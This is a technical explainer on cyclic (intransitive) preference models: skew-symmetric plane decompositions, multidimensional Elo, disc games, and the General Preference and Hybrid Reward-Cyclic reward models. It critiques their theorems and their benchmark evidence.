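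### Why the dimensions come in pairs

A full table of cyclic scores has one entry for each pair of players. To compress the table, we can store numbers for each player instead, and skew-symmetry lets us find exactly how few each player needs to reproduce it.

Write the scores as a matrix S, so that swapping rows and columns changes every sign. For any vector x, the product x · Sx equals its own negative and must be zero. S therefore sends every vector in a direction perpendicular to it, or to zero. The matrix S² is symmetric and has no positive eigenvalues, so unless S is zero there is a unit vector u with S²u = −λ²u for some λ > 0. Define v = −Su/λ. Then v is also a unit vector, it is perpendicular to u, and

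Su = −λv, Sv = λu.

Within the plane of u and v, S is a quarter turn combined with a stretch by λ. It also keeps vectors perpendicular to this plane perpendicular to it, so the same argument works on what remains, until only zeros are left. The whole matrix is a sum of such planes:

S = Σ_l λ_l (u_l v_lᵀ − v_l u_lᵀ).

Each plane adds 2 to the rank, so the rank is always even. A table of rank 2k needs k planes, and n players never need more than n/2. In each plane a player is a point with two coordinates. If the points absorb λ, the plane adds

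u(A) v(B) − v(A) u(B)

to the score of A against B, which is the product of the two points' distances from the origin and the sine of the angle between them. Three points spaced evenly on a circle around the origin give a balanced cycle.

Any table for three players fits in one plane. The vectors A = (1, 0), B = (2, 2) and C = (0, 1) reproduce the worked example without separate rewards. For A against B, the formula gives 1 × 2 − 0 × 2 = 2, and it also gives the correct scores for the other two pairs. A Bradley-Terry table of any size also fits in one plane, with u equal to the reward and v equal to 1 for every player.

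This explains why blade-chest needs so many dimensions. The inner-product version with d-dimensional vectors adds the contributions of d planes, so d must reach about half the number of players before the model can represent every possible table of scores. A vector model saves parameters only if a few planes account for most of the scores.

### Multidimensional Elo

Balduzzi and colleagues keep a rating for the transitive component and approximate the cyclic component with k planes. Their multidimensional Elo, or mElo, predicts

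P(A beats B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) + Σ_l [u_l(A) v_l(B) − v_l(A) u_l(B)] ),

with the sum running over the k planes. Each player has 2k + 1 numbers, which the system can update after every match as ordinary Elo does.

They fitted the one-plane version to results among eight Go programs: seven variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. Three of the eight form a cycle. One AlphaGo variant uses a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another uses a policy network, which suggests moves.

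| Match | Actual win rate | Elo | mElo, one plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network beats policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three matches, while mElo predicts the right one in all three. Across all eight programs, the typical error in a win rate falls from about 11 percentage points with Elo to about 5 with mElo. But Balduzzi and colleagues describe no held-out matches, and the model fits 28 win rates using 24 numbers, which are subject to some constraints. The result shows that one plane can describe this cycle, but it is weak evidence that the model would predict new matches.

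The row-average formula also has limits on real data, as the 100% in the table shows. A perfect record has infinite log-odds, so its row has no finite average. Fitting the model to the match results by minimizing a prediction loss avoids this problem.

### The disc decomposition

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, object to assuming in advance that the transitive part has the form of an Elo rating. Suppose player 1 beats players 2 and 3 55% of the time each, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. The correct order is 1, 2, 3. But if every pair plays equally often, player 2 wins the most games, so Elo rates player 2 above player 1 and wrongly predicts that player 2 will usually beat player 1.

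They break the whole score table into planes instead, without subtracting a rating first. They call the game in each plane a disc game and prove that, apart from borderline cases, it must be one of two things. If the players' points surround the origin, the game is fully cyclic, meaning that one loop of wins runs through all the players. If the points all lie on one side of the origin, the game is transitive. In the transitive case one can rotate the axes until every v is positive and rewrite the score as

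s(A, B) = v(A) v(B) [t(A) − t(B)], where t = u/v.

Here t is a player's strength, which determines who is the favourite, and v is the player's consistency, which determines how reliably the favourite wins. Elo is the case where all players are equally consistent. At most one plane in the decomposition can be transitive, because the planes' v vectors must be perpendicular, and two vectors with only positive entries are never perpendicular.

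In the disc decomposition, the worked example's three points lie on one side of the origin and give strengths of 1, 0 and −1, with consistencies of about 0.71, 2.83 and 0.71. This method therefore treats the table as entirely transitive, while row averages make a third of it cyclic. The results differ because Balduzzi and colleagues count any departure from Bradley-Terry as cyclic, while a disc game counts as transitive whenever its majorities follow a ranking. A figure for "the cyclic component" is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

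Bertrand and colleagues tested how many planes a table needs by mixing the scores of an Elo game with those of a cyclic disc game, hiding 20% of the entries and predicting them. The figures are mean squared errors in win probability:

| Share of Elo game in the mix | Elo | One plane | Two planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |
| 75% | 0.010 | 0.0098 | 0.0007 |
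| 50% | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.0025 |
| 25% | 0.063 | 0.012 | 0.0006 |
| 0% | 0.079 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |

One plane can represent either pure game but barely improves on Elo in an even mix of the two, which has a rank of up to four and so needs two planes. The researchers report that their method beats mElo with fewer parameters. But their version of mElo subtracts average win probabilities, while the original subtracts average log-odds. Their version has an error of 0.0027 on the pure Elo game, which the original formula can represent exactly, so the comparison is weak evidence against mElo.

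### How cyclic real games are

Bertrand and colleagues compare games by the shape of their largest plane, but neither they nor Balduzzi and colleagues give the cyclic component of a real game as a share of the total. Bertrand and colleagues used over 4.7 million chess games between strong players on the website Lichess, and the largest plane was fully transitive once they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times. StarCraft II, a strategy game that experts consider partly cyclic, looked less transitive than chess even among pairs with more than 200 matches.

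Among games between computer programs, the gains over Elo were largest for Blotto, in which players divide troops between battlefields, and Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker. Both have a reputation for cycles. On human StarCraft II matches the gains were smaller, and the model overfitted without a penalty that pulled every player's consistency towards 1.

Bower, in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, counts violations of transitivity directly. A weak violation is a majority cycle, while a strong violation is any failure of strong stochastic transitivity:

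| Data | Triples | Strong violations | Weak violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 4,793 | 23% | 14% |
| NBA basketball | 2,654 | 54% | 10% |
| Nascar races | 65,003 | 41% | 6% |
| Sushi, larger set | 139,992 | 47% | 4% |
| Sushi, smaller set | 120 | 23% | 0% |
| Jester (jokes) | 161,700 | 9% | 0.05% |

Chance inflates these figures where pairs have met only a few times, but strong violations still far outnumber cycles in every row. Much of a vector model's gain over Bradley-Terry may therefore come from fitting uneven margins within a ranking, as in the worked example. The sports data also contain more cycles than the joke and sushi data, which are closer to what annotators judge.

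Later statistical work has mostly dealt with estimation. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, assume only that the table is approximately low-rank, meaning that a few planes capture most of it. Fitting is then a convex problem, so it avoids the poor local solutions that are possible with blade-chest. They prove that their estimator is minimax optimal, meaning roughly that no other method has a better worst-case rate of error, even with sparse data in which most pairs never meet. They tested the method on StarCraft II and tennis. Okahara and colleagues put the transitive-cyclic split inside a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each component instead of a single estimate. The split has since also been used in a reward model for language-model responses.

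All the vector models above learn a player's coordinates from that player's own matches. This works for a chess player with hundreds of recorded games, but a new player has no coordinates, so the model cannot predict their results. Almost every response that a language model samples is also new, so a preference model for responses has to compute the coordinates from the text.

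## The General Preference Model: embedding responses to represent cycles

In the General Preference Model of Zhang and colleagues, a language model processes the prompt and a response, and an output layer turns the result into a vector. A fixed formula then turns two such vectors into a preference score. The formula is the same sum over planes that Balduzzi and colleagues used for Go programs. The main change is that a neural network computes the vectors, so the model can score a response that nobody has compared before.

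### From text to a preference score

An ordinary reward model's last layer outputs one number. The General Preference Model instead has an embedding head with 2k outputs, two for each of k planes. Zhang and colleagues tried 2, 4, 6 and 8 outputs. The model then divides the output vector by its length, so every preference embedding has length 1. The researchers do this to keep training stable and to bound the scores, since the convergence proof for their policy-training method requires bounded scores.

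To compare two responses, the model applies a skew-symmetric operator R to one embedding and takes the inner product with the other. In each plane, R sends the point (u, v) to (−v, u), which is a quarter turn anticlockwise. Writing z(A) for the embedding of A, the paper's Definition 4.3 gives

s(A, B) = R z(A) · z(B) = Σ_l [u_l(A) v_l(B) − v_l(A) u_l(B)].

A response scores zero against itself, because a quarter turn makes any vector perpendicular to where it started.

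The operator R stays fixed during training. Zhang and colleagues prove that this does not limit what the model can express if R must be skew-symmetric (Rᵀ = −R) and preserve lengths (RᵀR = I). Together, these conditions give R² = −I, so applying R twice reverses every vector, and R must be a quarter turn in each of k perpendicular planes. The embedding head can learn how those planes are oriented. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains policies with this model, traces the underlying idea to a generalization of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, the standard theory in which people rank gambles by their expected utility. The generalization replaces the difference of utilities with a skew-symmetric formula, which lets the theory describe cycles.

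The next component is the scale gate, which gives each plane a weight λ_l(x) ≥ 0 that depends only on the prompt x:

s(A, B) = Σ_l λ_l(x) [u_l(A) v_l(B) − v_l(A) u_l(B)].

A request for code could then put most of the weight on one plane and a request for a poem on another. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the planes may represent aspects such as helpfulness, correctness and style, but their experiments do not test this. In the code on their model card, *GPM Gemma 2B*, the gate is a linear layer applied to the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, followed by a softmax that makes the weights positive and sum to 1. If there is only one plane, its weight is always 1, so the gate has no effect.

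Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as a Bradley-Terry reward model, with the score in place of the reward difference. For a comparison in which the annotator preferred w to l, the loss is

−log σ(s(w, l) / τ),

where τ is a constant that the researchers set to 0.1 after tuning it on a validation set. (They call it β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty on policy drift.) If the data give a probability p that w wins instead of a single verdict, the loss becomes the average over the two outcomes, weighted by p and 1 − p.

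The vectors have length 1, so with weights that sum to 1, s always lies between −1 and 1. If s itself were the log-odds, as in the paper's definition, no response could win more than 73.1% of the time. Dividing s by the constant 0.1 extends the log-odds to between −10 and 10, which allows win rates of up to 99.995%.

### Three responses on a circle

With one plane, every response is a point on a circle of radius 1. Put three responses at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

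| Response | Angle | Embedding | After the quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.866) | (−0.866, −0.5) |
| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.866) | (0.866, −0.5) |

For A against B, the score is 0 × (−0.5) + 1 × 0.866 = 0.866. For B against C it is 0.433 + 0.433 = 0.866, and for C against A it is also 0.866. If the scores are treated as log-odds, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with a probability of 70.4%. Dividing the scores by τ = 0.1 first, as the trained model does, raises each probability to 99.98%. Bradley-Terry would give 50% for all three pairs.

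The score on this circle is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B. Each response therefore beats those less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to those less than half a turn behind. Four evenly spaced responses form a cycle in which each one beats the next and ties with the one opposite, while in a cycle of five, each one beats the next two.

The paper uses two sign conventions. Its definition turns the embedding of A, but its theorems and its formula with the scale gate turn the embedding of B, which reverses every sign. Under the second convention, the same three vectors make B beat A, C beat B, and A beat C. The theorems hold either way, because mirroring the vectors restores the original direction. But applying the wrong convention to a trained model's embeddings reverses all of its preferences. The code on the model card follows the definition.

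Because the General Preference Model allows cycles, it cannot rely on transitivity to predict a missing comparison. Suppose the training data contain A over B and B over C, but no comparison of A with C. Bradley-Terry adds the two reward differences and predicts a strong preference for A. On the circle, the loss is smallest when B is a quarter turn ahead of A and C is a quarter turn ahead of B. That puts C directly opposite A, where the score is zero and the prediction is 50%. In practice the network computes all three embeddings from text, so it may still predict the missing comparison from what it learned on similar responses.

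### One pass per response

Earlier preference models that take both responses as input could already represent cycles. Given the prompt followed by responses A and B, these models predict which response an annotator would choose. Because they make a separate prediction for each pair, the predictions don't have to fit a ranking.

A pair-reading model needs a separate pass through the network for each pair, so comparing all pairs of K responses takes K(K − 1)/2 passes. It also has position bias, because a language model processes text from left to right and treats the first response differently from the second. According to Zhang and colleagues, shuffling the order during training reduces this bias, but the output remains highly asymmetric. Running every pair in both orders and averaging the results would remove the bias but double the computation. The General Preference Model reads each response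 once, on its own, so there is no first or second position.

| Responses | General Preference Model | Pair-reading model, one order | Pair-reading model, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |
| 64 | 64 | 2,016 | 4,032 |

The General Preference Model still has to calculate a score for every pair of responses, but each score takes only a few multiplications once the responses are embedded. Embedding K responses takes K passes, the same number an ordinary reward model needs to score them, so the General Preference Model can represent cycles with nearly the same amount of computation.

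The difference in computation is larger than the number of passes suggests, because a pair-reading model processes two responses in each pass. With a prompt of 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and eight responses of 500 tokens each, the General Preference Model processes 5,600 tokens. A pair-reading model processes 33,600 in one order, or 67,200 in both. The saving is small with only two responses and matters most when a developer samples many responses to the same prompt and compares all of them, as some policy-training methods do.

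Reading the responses separately may also lose information. If two responses give different dates for the same event, a model that reads them together can detect the disagreement and focus on it. The General Preference Model has to produce each embedding from one response alone. Zhang and colleagues compare its accuracy only with that of Bradley-Terry reward models, so their experiments do not show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by reading the responses separately.

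### What the expressiveness theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues call their model fully expressive. They prove in Theorem 4.4 that vectors with 2n coordinates can exactly reproduce any table of preference scores among n responses.

The proof gives each response its own plane. In A's plane, the first coordinate is 1 for A and 0 for every other response, and the second coordinate of each response X is half of A's score against X. When the model compares A with B, only their two planes contribute. A's plane adds ½ s(A, B), and B's plane adds −½ s(B, A), which equals ½ s(A, B), so the total is s(A, B).

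This construction copies the whole table into the vectors, so the theorem does not show that a few numbers per response are enough. A second theorem in the paper uses the plane decomposition to show that n coordinates are enough for n responses when n is even. The dimension still grows with the number of responses, while a trained model has a fixed number of outputs. Six coordinates are enough for any table of seven responses, but some tables of eight responses need eight. In a single plane, no response can beat every member of a cycle that surrounds the origin. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) addresses this case and proposes a successor to the model.

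A language model can produce an enormous number of responses to one prompt, so no practical embedding dimension is large enough to represent every possible set of preferences over them. Whether this matters depends on how many planes it takes to represent real preferences, which nobody has measured for language-model responses. The theorem also assumes that the vectors can be chosen freely, but in the model a network has to compute them from text, and training has to find weights that do this well.

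### Unit length and the Bradley-Terry case

As in the game models, the embedding (r, 1) in a single plane reproduces Bradley-Terry. But its length, √(r² + 1), varies with the reward r, so a model that scales every vector to length 1 cannot use these embeddings.

With one plane, such a model can only approximate Bradley-Terry. The approximation is good when the responses are close together on the circle and poor when they are far apart:

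| Angles of A, B and C | Log-odds, A over B | Log-odds, B over C | Log-odds, A over C | Bradley-Terry value for A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 10°, 20° | 1.74 | 1.74 | 3.42 | 3.47 |
| 0°, 60°, 120° | 8.66 | 8.66 | 8.66 | 17.3 |
| 0°, 80°, 160° | 9.85 | 9.85 | 3.42 | 19.7 |

All three rows have the same ranking, A, B, C. In the last row, though, the model assigns a lower probability to A beating C than to either A beating B or B beating C.

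A second plane solves this. The model can shrink all the vectors (r, 1) by the same factor until each is shorter than 1, then add a component in a fixed direction in the second plane to bring each embedding's total length to 1. These added components all lie on one line through the origin, so they contribute nothing to the score, and only the reward difference remains. With four or more coordinates, the model can therefore reproduce Bradley-Terry exactly, provided that no reward difference exceeds the limit of 10 in log-odds.

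The same method can represent weaker cycles. Three unit vectors in one plane form a balanced cycle only if they are 120 degrees apart, which gives win rates of 99.98% when τ = 0.1. For a balanced cycle with 80% win rates, the vectors need shorter components in that plane and components in a second plane to keep their total length at one.

Zhang and colleagues describe the Bradley-Terry reward model as their model with an embedding dimension of 1. This description is imprecise because the operator needs an even number of coordinates. The baseline in their experiments is a separate model with one output, trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which does not divide by 0.1.

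### The test on constructed cycles

To find out whether the model can learn cycles in practice, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets from UltraFeedback's ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three responses where switching from one criterion to another produces a cycle. The paper gives these ratings for three responses to a request for the history of the Mississippi Arts Center:

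| Response | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 17 |

Response A beats B on honesty, B beats C on truthfulness, and C beats A on helpfulness. Recording each result as a preference without its criterion produces a cycle, but adding up each response's four ratings gives the ranking C, A, B. The direction of the cycle is also arbitrary, because comparing A and B on truthfulness, A and C on honesty, and B and C on helpfulness reverses all three preferences.

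Zhang and colleagues present this example as evidence that cycles can occur without a change of criteria. They say that A is more accurate than B, that some evaluators prefer B to C because it discusses the right institution, and that others prefer C to A because it is more thorough. But this describes different people with different priorities, as in the Condorcet paradox. The first reason is also hard to reconcile with B's higher truthfulness score. Their second example, about a school cooking competition, also relies on a different reason for each preference in the cycle.

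Each dataset contained between 216 and 363 instances and left out one of the four criteria. The researchers trained both kinds of model on top of Gemma-2B-it, a small language model from Google, using 50 passes through the data, one example at a time.

| Criteria used to build the cycles | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
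| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

A strict ranking can match at most two of the three links in a cycle, so the Bradley-Terry baseline can score at most 66.7%. If every link counts equally, a score of 62.4% means that it matched two links in about 87% of the cycles and one link in the rest. The two models differ by roughly 37 points on three of the datasets, and the 66.7% limit accounts for 33 of those points.

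The 100% accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers separated training pairs from test pairs, and their description, "on the training dataset but with different comparison pairs", leaves this unclear. The Bradley-Terry baseline's 62% suggests that the test pairs either overlapped with the training pairs or came from cycles the model had not seen. If the researchers had held back one link from each cycle, a Bradley-Terry model that had learned A over B and B over C would have predicted A over C and got almost every test pair wrong. If they had held back two, a well-fitted baseline would have scored at most 50%.

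The wording better fits an overlap between the training and test cycles. In that case, the result shows that the network can store a few hundred cyclic comparisons after seeing them 50 times, which a scalar reward cannot do at any size, but not that it can recognize a cycle among new responses. If the test cycles were new, the model must have learned from the text which criterion decided each comparison. That would be a stronger result, though it would still only cover cycles that the researchers created by changing the criterion.

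### RewardBench

Zhang and colleagues also trained on ordinary preference data, making two passes through Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 comparisons. They used two base models, Gemma-2B-it and the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Meta. They tested the trained models on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a model picks the better of two responses. Its four sections cover open-ended chat, harder chat questions with tricks or subtle differences, safety, and reasoning, which includes code and mathematics.

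| Model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Bradley-Terry | 67.32 | 63.37 | 85.68 | 83.04 | 74.85 |
| Gemma-2B, 6 coordinates | 79.61 | 75.66 | 85.27 | 88.61 | 82.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Bradley-Terry | 88.55 | 85.75 | 91.49 | 96.47 | 90.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8 coordinates | 93.58 | 87.50 | 91.08 | 95.44 | 91.90 |

On Gemma, the General Preference Model gained about 12 points in both chat sections and nearly 6 in reasoning, with almost no change in safety. On Llama, it gained 5 points in the chat section and nearly 2 in the harder one, but lost 1 in reasoning and just under half a point in safety.

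These figures are for the best dimension on each base model, which the researchers identified on the benchmark itself. The other dimensions also beat the baseline:

| Coordinates | Gemma-2B average | Llama-3.1-8B average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bradley-Terry) | 74.85 | 90.56 |
| 2 | 80.33 | 91.37 |
| 4 | 80.43 | 91.60 |
| 6 | 82.29 | 91.86 |
| 8 | 81.00 | 91.90 |

The first plane accounts for most of the improvement: 5.48 of the 7.44 points on Gemma and 0.81 of the 1.34 on Llama. Further planes add little, and the best number is uncertain. In the first version of the paper, *General Preference Modeling with Preference Representations for Aligning Language Models* (2024), eight coordinates were best for Gemma and six for Llama, but the later result was the reverse.

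The baseline score also changed between the two versions. The first version reported an average of 68.9 for Bradley-Terry on Gemma and 74.5 for the best General Preference Model, while the later version reported 74.85 for Bradley-Terry. Only the later version mentions removing overlap between the training data and the benchmark, so the data may have differed. Even so, the baseline score rose between versions by as much as the improvement the first version reported for the new model.

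The paper's ablations give some idea of how much scores vary by chance. At every embedding dimension, the researchers trained the model with and without the scale gate, and with and without unit length. If these experiments used the gate from the published code, it had no effect with two coordinates, so the versions with and without it were the same model. Their average scores still differed by 0.06 and 0.82 points on Gemma and by 0.29 and 0.76 on Llama. Differences of almost a point may therefore be noise from training. The gain of 7.44 points on Gemma is far larger than that, but the gain of 1.34 on Llama is only somewhat larger.

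The ablations also give little support for the individual parts. Zhang and colleagues say that unit length consistently improves models that have a gate. It does on Llama, but on Gemma unit length lowers the average for three of the four dimensions. All 16 Gemma variants scored between 80.18 and 82.29, well above Bradley-Terry. On Llama, 3 of the 16 scored below Bradley-Terry.

### Cycles or a more flexible output?

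The gains on RewardBench do not show that the model learned any cycles. Each item is a choice between one better and one worse response, and a scalar reward can always put two responses in the right order, so a perfect Bradley-Terry model would score 100%. Something about the General Preference Model helped Gemma choose correctly more often, but none of those choices required representing cycles.

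The ablations show that neither the gate nor unit-length embeddings explain the improvement on Gemma. A model with two coordinates and neither of these features averaged 80.98, more than 6 points above Bradley-Terry. It differs from that baseline in having a second output and, if the researchers kept the same loss, in dividing the score by 0.1.

Dividing by 0.1 makes any change to the output layer have ten times the effect on the predicted log-odds, which could affect how well the model fits after only two passes through the data. It does not change which rankings a scalar reward can represent, because the network could make its rewards ten times larger instead. Training a Bradley-Terry model with the same constant would show how much of the gain comes from the scaling, but Zhang and colleagues do not report doing so.

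The second output could also help without creating any cycles. Bertrand and colleagues showed that, for games, one plane can represent a ranking in which each player has a strength and a consistency. A reward model with a similar structure could learn that some responses win by reliable margins while others divide annotators. Fitting those margins better during training might improve the model's choices on new pairs.

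The researchers' other evidence has the same limitation. Policies they trained with the model's scores had higher win rates on AlpacaEval than policies trained with Bradley-Terry rewards, but those win rates come from comparing one pair of responses at a time, and longer answers also raise them.

A direct test would be to collect several new responses to each prompt, find the triples for which the trained model predicts a cycle, and have annotators compare all three pairs more than once. If the annotators' majorities formed the same cycles more often than noise could explain, the model would have learned something that no scalar reward can represent. It would also help to measure the size of the cyclic component of the model's scores on ordinary data. If it were close to zero, the extra coordinates would be serving some purpose other than representing cycles. Zhang and colleagues report neither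 measurement.

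## The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model: separating a ranking from its cycles

Three flawed answers to a question can form a cycle, with each losing to another on a different criterion, while a fourth answer without their flaws beats all three. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang and colleagues argue that the General Preference Model has trouble with this pattern because the same embeddings have to represent both the cycle and the answer that ranks above it. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model restores an ordinary reward alongside the embeddings.

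### Why one plane is not enough

D is the dominant response, and A, B and C form the cycle. In a single plane, D beats another response exactly when that response is less than half a turn ahead of D. The two responses' distances from the origin affect only the size of the score.

If D beats A, B and C, all three therefore lie in the half-circle that starts at D. Their angles measured from D are all between 0° and 180°, so any two differ by less than 180°, and the response with the smaller angle beats the one with the larger. The angles thus rank A, B and C, so the three cannot form a cycle. Nor can a response lose to every member of a cycle, because the members would then all lie in the half-circle behind it and be ranked in the same way.

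Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021) proved in *A Theory of Tournament Representations* that one plane can reproduce every majority, though not necessarily its size, if there are no ties and no response beats or loses to all three members of a cycle. They also examined 114 tables of majorities from elections and from surveys on topics such as sushi and cars, each table covering 5 to 23 items. One plane was enough for 76 of them. In the other 38, some item beat or lost to a whole cycle. Such patterns are therefore fairly common in real data, though none of these tables covers language-model responses.

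### More planes

Huang and colleagues' theorem has two parts. The first is that embeddings can represent a cycle with a dominant response if and only if they have at least two planes. Their construction uses the first plane for the cycle and the second for D:

| Response | First plane | Second plane |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (−0.5, 0.866) | (1, 0) |
| C | (−0.5, −0.866) | (1, 0) |
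| D | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |

The second plane adds nothing to the scores among A, B and C, because all three occupy the same point in it. D scores zero against them in the first plane and 1 in the second, so it beats all three. Dividing the vectors of A, B and C by √2 gives every embedding a length of 1 without changing the sign of any score. A longer cycle also works, with its members spaced evenly around the circle in the first plane.

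The second part of the theorem is that, for any fixed number of planes, some cycle has no embedding that can accommodate a dominant response. The proof places the members of a long cycle evenly around a circle and repeats this arrangement in every plane. D's score against each member then follows a sine wave around the circle, so with enough members the score must be negative for some of them.

This proves only that D does not fit with those particular vectors. The same cycle, with the same scores, also fits in one plane if its members are further from the origin, which leaves the other planes free for D. Two planes can therefore represent the proof's example.

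A fixed embedding can represent the simple loop in Huang and colleagues' proof, but a corrected version of their claim holds for more complicated patterns. Rajkumar and colleagues show that a proof must rule out every arrangement of the vectors, and they give a pattern that two planes cannot represent. In it, eleven responses each beat five of the other ten, any two of the eleven beat exactly two responses in common, and a twelfth response beats all eleven. They also prove that the number of coordinates needed to represent every possible table of majorities grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of responses, so any fixed embedding eventually has too few.

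### Adding the reward back

The researchers compare preferences to the board game Stratego, where a higher-ranked piece normally captures a lower one. The marshal beats the miner, but the miner defuses the mine and the mine destroys the marshal. A single ranking explains the outcome of most encounters, with a small cycle explaining the rest.

The hybrid model uses one language model with three output heads. One produces a reward, one produces an embedding of length 1, and one is a gate that computes a weight λ_l for each plane from the prompt x. The score is

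s(A, B) = [r(A) − r(B)] + e(A, B),

e(A, B) = Σ_l λ_l(x)² [u_l(A) v_l(B) − v_l(A) u_l(B)].

The weights are squared because the gate multiplies both embeddings. For a comparison in which the annotator preferred w to l, the loss is

−log σ(C₁ [r(w) − r(l)] + C₂ e(w, l)),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that set how much each term counts. The paper's appendix instead divides the whole score by 0.1, which is the same as setting both constants to 10.

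A high enough reward makes a response dominant. Suppose there is one plane with a weight of 1, so e is always between −1 and 1. If A, B and C form a cycle and all have a reward of 0, a response with a reward of 2 beats each of them by at least 1, whatever its embedding.

The model also clips each reward to a range from −δ to δ, which keeps training stable and limits how far ahead one response can score. Two responses whose raw rewards are both above δ receive the same reward, so only the embeddings can separate them. The guarantee of dominance therefore requires a clipping range wide enough for the reward difference to outweigh the embedding term. It also requires enough planes to represent the cycle. With one plane, the hybrid's score table has rank at most four, so it cannot represent the twelve-response pattern either.

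The formula is older than the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model. If the blade of A has the entries λ_l(x) u_l(A) and its chest has the entries λ_l(x) v_l(A), the score is exactly the inner-product version of Chen and Joachims' blade-chest model, including its ratings. It also has the form of multidimensional Elo. Huang and colleagues cite Chen and Joachims when they write the embedding term this way in their appendix, but they present the combined model as new. They add the gate, the clipping, the unit-length rule and a network that computes all the numbers from text.

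An embedding model can represent a reward difference with two coordinates, so a hybrid with two embedding coordinates and a reward, which the paper writes as 2+1, is a special case of a four-coordinate embedding model whose vectors can have any length. The hybrid cannot represent anything that the larger model cannot, so any advantage over it would have to come from being easier to train.

### The test with a dominant response

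To test this, Huang and colleagues built another synthetic dataset from UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt. They used Zhang and colleagues' method to build a cycle of three responses, then added a fourth that beats the other three on the selected criteria. Each prompt then has six pairs, three that include the dominant response and three that make up the cycle.

Both kinds of model learned in two stages. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75%, the score of a model that always chooses the dominant response and guesses on the cycle. It then rose towards 100% as the models learned the cycle. The hybrids finished the first stage sooner than the four-coordinate embedding model and ended with higher accuracy. The two-coordinate embedding model failed to learn the cycle.

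The half-circle argument predicts that last result. One plane can match at most five of the six pairs, or 83.3%. A Bradley-Terry model has the same maximum, which it could reach by ranking the dominant response first and matching two of the cycle's three links. The model with four coordinates could in principle match all six pairs, so the hybrid's lead over it is evidence that a separate reward makes the pattern easier to learn. But the researchers created all of these patterns, so the test does not measure how often a developer would need to represent one.

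### RewardBench 2

The main evidence on ordinary preference data comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a newer and harder benchmark. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked language models. The final score is the unweighted average of the scores in six domains.

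Huang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry, embedding and hybrid models on the same Skywork comparisons, using the same two base models as Zhang and colleagues. The table also converts their percentages for each domain into the total number of prompts that each model got right:

| Model | Gemma-2B average | Gemma-2B prompts | Llama-3.1-8B average | Llama-3.1-8B prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 1,166 | 70.10 | 1,422 |
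| Embedding, 2 coordinates | 55.32 | 1,139 | 70.08 | 1,438 |
| Embedding, 4 coordinates | 56.40 | 1,161 | 69.69 | 1,434 |
| Hybrid, 2+1 | 57.63 | 1,199 | 70.95 | 1,454 |
| Hybrid, 4+1 | 57.12 | 1,188 | 70.67 | 1,451 |

The embedding model's advantage over Bradley-Terry almost disappears. Its best version leads by 0.47 points on Gemma and trails by 0.02 on Llama. The lead on Gemma depends on how the domains are weighted, since Bradley-Terry got five more prompts right overall. The 2+1 hybrid beats both by either measure. It got 33 more prompts right than Bradley-Terry on Gemma and 32 more on Llama, each a little under 2% of the benchmark.

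Most of these extra prompts are in Factuality and Focus, which test whether a model can spot false statements and off-topic answers. The 2+1 hybrid did worse than Bradley-Terry in Math, by one prompt on Gemma and eight on Llama, although the paper says the hybrid "dominates in complex reasoning tasks".

The paper emphasizes the Ties domain, which contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On Llama, the 2+1 hybrid scored 74.51%, compared with 73.53% for both Bradley-Terry and the four-coordinate embedding model. Malik and colleagues report 102 prompts in this domain, so the hybrid got 76 right and the other two models got 75. On Gemma, the hybrid got 40 right, compared with 38 for Bradley-Terry.

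These figures also may not measure how a model handles equally good answers. The official Ties score combines two tests. A model passes the first if it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, and the second if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Only the second test penalizes a model for strongly preferring one correct answer to another. All of Huang and colleagues' Ties figures correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 102, which suggests that they used plain accuracy and left out the second test.

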